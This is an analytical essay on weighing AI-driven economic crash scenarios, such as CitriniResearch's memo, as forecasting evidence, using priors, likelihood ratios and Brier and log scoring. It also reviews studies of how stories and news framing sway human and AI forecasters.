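> We see a 4% chance that funds holding at least a tenth of US private credit will suspend all withdrawals before 2029, and a 1% chance that this happens mainly because AI has ruined software companies. Everything in italics is invented. *In March 2028, Carol Jensen, a retired bus driver, opens a letter from the fund that holds her savings. Larkfield, a payroll software company, has missed a loan payment, and the fund has frozen withdrawals. She had planned to use the money for a new roof.* At the end of 2025, 19% of private credit funds' direct loans were to companies that sell software by subscription, according to the Bank for International Settlements. That figure is already public. We add the argument that these companies could all lose customers at once and default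 together. *In a more likely version of 2028, Larkfield loses a third of its customers, and its lenders give it two more years to pay. Carol's letter is an ordinary statement, with a smaller gain than last year's. She orders the roof.* We will review this forecast in January 2029. We have bet that the shares of two private credit managers will fall.

The new version keeps Carol because she shows what a freeze would mean to a saver. It drops the mention of half of Ohio, which made Larkfield seem important without supporting the argument. It is also about three times as long and less exciting, so fewer people would probably finish or share it.

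A trial comparing the two versions could show whether the six practices together lower readers' estimates of a freeze, but not which practices are responsible. Lower estimates wouldn't necessarily be more accurate, because readers might have just copied the 4%.

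## How to weigh and score a scenario as an input to forecasts

Few authors state a probability, so most readers have to decide for themselves how far a scenario should move their forecasts. One way is to write down a probability before reading, then change it only in response to new facts and arguments. Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole, but each part guards against an error seen in experiments.

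Citrini's memo is a good test case because official figures will show whether US unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 falls 38% by June 2028. All probabilities in this example are illustrative.

### A probability before reading

The reader first needs a question with a clear answer. In this case, the question is whether, by the end of June 2028, unemployment will reach 10% in any month and the S&P 500 will close at least 38% below an earlier peak. A crisis that meets both conditions counts even if AI didn't cause it.

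The size of the fall depends on the peak it is measured from. CitriniResearch starts from an imagined high of nearly 8,000 in October 2026, which would leave the index at about 4,960. That is 32% below the 7,286 that economists expected for the end of 2027 in the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Project Steady Rates of Real GDP Growth and Steady Unemployment Rate* (2025).

Since 1950, unemployment has reached 10% in three episodes (1982–83, 2009 and 2020), and stocks have fallen by 38% or more in three (1973–74, 2000–02 and 2007–09). Both happened together only in the crisis of 2007–09. One case in 76 years gives a starting probability of about 1.3% a year, or 3% over the 28 months between the memo and its imagined date.

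A single case is weak evidence for a rate, so the reader should also look at current conditions. The Philadelphia Fed, a branch of the US central bank, surveys professional forecasters every quarter. In the last survey before the memo, *Forecasters Predict Slightly Higher Growth in 2025 and 2026*, the median forecast for unemployment in 2028 was 4.3%. A reader might therefore lower the 3% a little, to 2%.

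The same surveys offer a rough check on whether the memo changed professionals' forecasts. The next round ran from February 20 to March 2, 2026, and most of the 37 forecasters replied in the final days, after the memo had become famous. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Predict Higher Growth in 2026* (2026) reports that their median forecast for 2028 rose by only 0.1 points and that their probabilities for different unemployment levels hardly changed. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters See Lower Growth in 2026* (2026) reports that those probabilities again changed little in May. These economists didn't come to expect Citrini's crisis. But if they had raised the chance of a disaster from 2% to 6%, the median would barely have moved, and the Philadelphia Fed might still have described the probabilities as little changed.

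### Sorting the claims

The next step is to list what the author claims and mark what is new. Suppose the reader follows technology closely but knows little about finance. Part of the list for CitriniResearch's memo might look like this:

| Claim | Kind | New to this reader? |
|---|---|---|
| AI coding tools improved sharply in late 2025 | Fact | No |
| Software companies charge per user, so their customers' layoffs cut their revenue | Argument | No |
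| AI agents will compare prices and avoid card fees | Argument | Yes, but it matters more for payment companies than for unemployment |
| Dismissed professionals spend less, and companies respond by buying more AI | Argument | Yes |
| Private credit funds have lent heavily to software companies, partly with life insurers' money | Fact | Yes |
| Zendesk defaults in September 2027 | Invention | No weight |

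Only two of the six claims are both new and relevant to the question. The reader should check the fact about private credit in another source before using it.

### Steps, other routes and the likelihood ratio

The reader can now estimate the probability of each step leading to the crisis in Citrini's scenario, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. Making these estimates with and without the new material shows how much it changes them.

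| Step | Without the new material | With it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do a large share of office work by 2027 | 40% | 40% |
| Companies cut staff fast enough to push unemployment above 6% | 15% | 15% |
| Lower spending leads to more layoffs, and nothing offsets it | 25% | 35% |
| Defaults on software loans spread through the financial system | 40% | 60% |
| Unemployment reaches 10% and stocks fall 38% by June 2028 | 50% | 50% |
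| Citrini's whole route | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| All other routes | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Total | 2.0% | 2.3% |

The other routes include a banking crisis, a war, a pandemic and a collapse in AI stocks because the technology disappoints. Together they account for 1.7%, which is the original 2% minus Citrini's route. Because this subtraction starts from the original estimate, the reader has to write that estimate down before reading the story. Someone who tries to reconstruct it afterward will probably remember having been more worried than they were.

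The new material doubles the probability of Citrini's route but hardly affects the total. Before rounding, the total rises from 2% to 2.33%, so the likelihood ratio of the new material is:

(0.0233 / 0.9767) / (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 1.17

A reader who instead finishes the memo at 6% has treated it as evidence with a ratio of about 3.1. As the table shows, even if the third and fourth steps were certain, Citrini's route would have a probability of only 3% and the total would be 4.7%. To reach 6%, the reader must also have changed their mind about steps on which the memo offered nothing new, which is a sign that the story itself influenced them.

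The right ratio depends on what the reader already believes about AI. The more likely the reader thinks the early steps are, the more it matters what would follow them. For example, someone who gives the first step 70% and the second 40% starts with a total of 3.1% and ends at 4.6%, a ratio of about 1.5.

Forecasters should weigh rebuttals the same way. Lichtenberg reports an argument from Citadel Securities that the rising price of computing power would slow automation. A reader who had never considered this argument should lower their estimate for the second step, which gives the rebuttal a ratio below 1. A reader who already knew it should keep their estimate the same, however authoritative the source.

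### When multiplying misleads

Multiplying steps is a useful defense against a smooth story, but it can also make a real danger look negligible.

One mistake is to multiply the probabilities of a scenario's steps without conditioning each one on the steps before it. Suppose the reader gives 10% unemployment a 4% chance, a 38% fall in stocks a 5% chance, and both together a 2% chance. Multiplying the first two gives 0.2%, a tenth of the reader's estimate for both, because it ignores the strong correlation between the events, which a severe financial crisis causes together.

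In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 2%. He had divided the campaign into six stages and given Trump roughly a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump won the nomination. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but a candidate who has survived three stages has shown strengths that should raise his estimated chance of surviving the fourth.

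The number of steps is also arbitrary, so a critic can make almost any forecast look absurd by dividing it into enough of them. Five steps at 80% each give a combined probability of 33%. If the critic splits every step in two, each half should get about 89%, which leaves the result unchanged. But 89% and 80% both feel like "likely", so the critic may give each half 80%, and ten steps at 80% give only 11%.

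A forecaster who lists only one route will also understate the outcome's probability. In the worked case, Citrini's route accounts for 0.3 of the original 2 percentage points, so a forecast based on it alone would be too low by a factor of almost seven. Ten unrelated routes with a 0.2% chance each add up to nearly 2%. But listing routes tends to inflate their total. The historical rate of about 3% is a useful check against both errors.

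AI systems that estimate the steps can make similar mistakes. Developers usually ask them about each event separately, and *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that the answers to related questions are inconsistent more often than not. Forcing the numbers to agree may just move the more accurate estimate toward the less accurate one. The paper recommends comparing the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast.

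### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule measures how far off the forecast was. The simplest Brier score for a yes-or-no question is:

Brier loss = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is half the version used in the trial of scenario training, which also counts the probability of the event not happening. The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

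log loss = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Lower is better for both. Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe.

Suppose the true chance of the crisis is 2%, and a story moves a forecaster from 2% to 6%. The expected Brier loss rises by the square of the error:

(0.06 − 0.02)² = 0.0016

The expected log loss rises by:

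0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.06) + 0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.94) ≈ 0.019

The Brier and log scores rank errors differently. If a second forecaster finds the scenario ridiculous and says 0.1%, that adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier loss, a quarter of what saying 6% adds. But it adds 0.041 to the expected log loss, more than twice what saying 6% adds, because the log penalty is severe when an event happens after a forecaster called it nearly impossible. Anyone who scores forecasts of rare disasters should therefore report both scores, since the choice between them may determine whether the alarmed reader or the dismissive one looks worse.

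### Why one scenario is not enough

There is a 98% chance that the crisis doesn't happen. In that case, the forecaster who said 6% has a Brier loss of 0.0036 and the one who said 2% has a loss of 0.0004, a difference hardly anyone would notice. If the crisis does happen, the losses are 0.8836 and 0.9604, so the 6% forecaster, who was misled by the story, gets the better score. That one lucky result offsets the extra loss from 24 questions on which the crisis didn't happen.

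Researchers would need about 200 independent questions to detect the damage from errors of this size, enough for the expected difference in Brier loss to be twice its standard error. With the log score, they would need almost 300, because a single surprise affects it so much. Ten questions about the same AI crash would not count as ten independent questions, since one event would settle them all.

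The figures so far do not support Citrini's scenario. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). It would have to rise six points in 19 months to reach 10% by June 2028, as the scenario describes. After December 2007, it took 22 months to rise five points. The median forecast for 2028 has also fallen, to 4.2%, in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026). A reader who gave the crisis a 2.3% chance in February should now give it less. But if the crisis never happens, that won't show whether 2%, 2.3% or 6% was the best forecast at the time.

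Opponents can learn more from early results if they agree beforehand on what those results would mean. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools negotiate "reputational bets", in which each side states how much it will change its mind if a given event occurs. Citrini and Citadel Securities could have done this in February for the unemployment rate at the end of 2026. Observers could then score each side on whether it changed its mind as much as it had promised, without waiting until 2028.

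### The missing experiment

No published trial has compared a long AI scenario with a control that presents the same content without the characters, invented headlines or plot, and then scored the readers' forecasts. Researchers could run one by randomly assigning people to read the full scenario, the control or nothing. Everyone would give probabilities for the same outcomes immediately and again a few weeks later.

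Comparing the control group with the group that read nothing would measure the effect of the content, and comparing the scenario group with the control group would measure the effect of the presentation. The second round of forecasts would show which effect lasts. The two may fade at different rates, since people in Graeber and colleagues' experiment forgot statistics much faster than stories. The forecasts must also be scored for accuracy, because a story could improve them, for example if readers had been giving too little weight to a real danger.

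*Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) offers a model for the control text. Participants repeatedly estimated which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. They knew how likely each kind of clue was if one suspect was guilty and how likely it was if the other was. Some clues named a suspect. Others described details of the investigation that were equally likely whichever suspect was guilty, so their likelihood ratio was exactly 1. A second group followed the same story, but each useless clue was replaced with a message that there was no new information. A third group solved the same problem with colored balls drawn from urns.

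After a useless clue, estimates moved by an average of 14.2 percentage points in the story, 10.3 with the balls and 5.1 when participants were told there was no new information. They should not have moved in any of these cases. The useless details shifted estimates more than the story around them did, which suggests adding a fourth group to the AI trial that would read the plot without the irrelevant detail.

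Unexpectedly, participants often went back to exactly 50%, as if the useless clue had canceled everything they had learned. In a case with two suspects, this makes people less certain. But if a reader who gave an AI crash a 2% chance also moved toward 50%, the change would look just like persuasion. Nobody has shown that this happens with rare events, where 50% is a much less natural place to return to.

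The AI trial would have to be large. In Musolff and colleagues' experiment, an irrelevant story acted like evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.18. If changes in readers' log odds have a standard deviation of 1, so that many readers double or halve their odds, an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small would require about 570 readers per group, compared with about 22 per text in Field's trial.

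Scoring would also require many questions, and therefore many scenarios. These should cover booms and uneventful years as well as crashes, because otherwise a single recession could make the most frightened readers look like good forecasters. Questions that can be settled within a few months would give results sooner, but those results might not apply to forecasts several years ahead.

### Are AI forecasters swayed by stories?

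The best AI forecasting systems have reached the level of superforecasters, as *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) notes. Many of them search the news before they answer, so a widely discussed scenario could easily be among the texts they use.

Confident wording affects AI models' probability estimates. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) had models estimate the probability of everyday statements, then gave them one more sentence of information, beginning with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 model setups, estimates moved 2 to 9 percentage points further when the sentence was presented as fact. The other two showed no clear difference. Hearsay deserves less weight than fact, so the difference is partly justified, though Jhang makes no claim about how large it should be. But an author can write "unemployment will rise" instead of "some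 analysts expect unemployment to rise" without knowing any more.

The evidence on whether repetition sways language models is mixed. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting claims about invented people and places. The models generally preferred claims from governments and newspapers to those from individuals, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), repetition slightly raised the truth ratings from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, but had no significant effect on those from another, GPT-5-nano. If repetition does sway a forecasting system, the system could count fifty news articles about one memo as fifty pieces of evidence.

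Two other studies come closer to testing style and detail. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the headline on the same Chinese news story changed how misleading and how severe four families of models judged it to be, but the models weren't making forecasts. Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked models for probabilities in *OptimismBench*. One favorable sentence, such as one about a founder's ten years of experience, raised two models' estimates by 13 to 15 points, and an unfavorable one lowered them by 7 to 10. But a founder's experience is real evidence, so the result doesn't show that the models overreacted.

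Cho and Koshiyama also found a bias that appears even without a story. They asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100%, but every model leaned toward either optimism or pessimism, 14 of them toward optimism. Anyone who asks an AI system for the probability of a crash should therefore also ask for the probability that it won't happen.

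Cho and Koshiyama tested five models for conjunction errors, and each made them in at most 10% of cases. Most people do far worse, but the models may have learned the famous examples. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on a well-known conjunction problem and on an edited version. Jev was right all 500 times on the original and wrong all 500 times on the edited one, with about 95% confidence.

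*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news improved some AI forecasts and worsened others, partly because models gave too much weight to rumors. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) found that false news moved small models' forecasts by the same amount whichever publisher was named. Even balanced articles raised the forecasts by 3 to 7 points on average, so a trial with AI forecasters needs a control text as much as one with people does. In a simulation in *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), misleading news also changed some decisions by AI trading agents.

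Average accuracy can hide a scenario's effect on forecasts. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) found that false news reports shifted the forecasts of leading AI systems but barely changed their average accuracy, because the reports pushed forecasts toward the right answer about as often as toward the wrong one. A scenario could do the same, so researchers should measure how far forecasts move as well as how accurate they are.

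None of these studies gave a strong AI forecaster the same facts and arguments with and without a story. This would be much easier to test on models than on people, because researchers can show each version to a fresh copy of the same model, which has no memory of the other version. They would need new scenarios, since a model trained after February 2026 has probably encountered Citrini's memo, the rebuttals and reports of the sell-off. They would also have to repeat the test on each new model, because models responded so differently to repetition.
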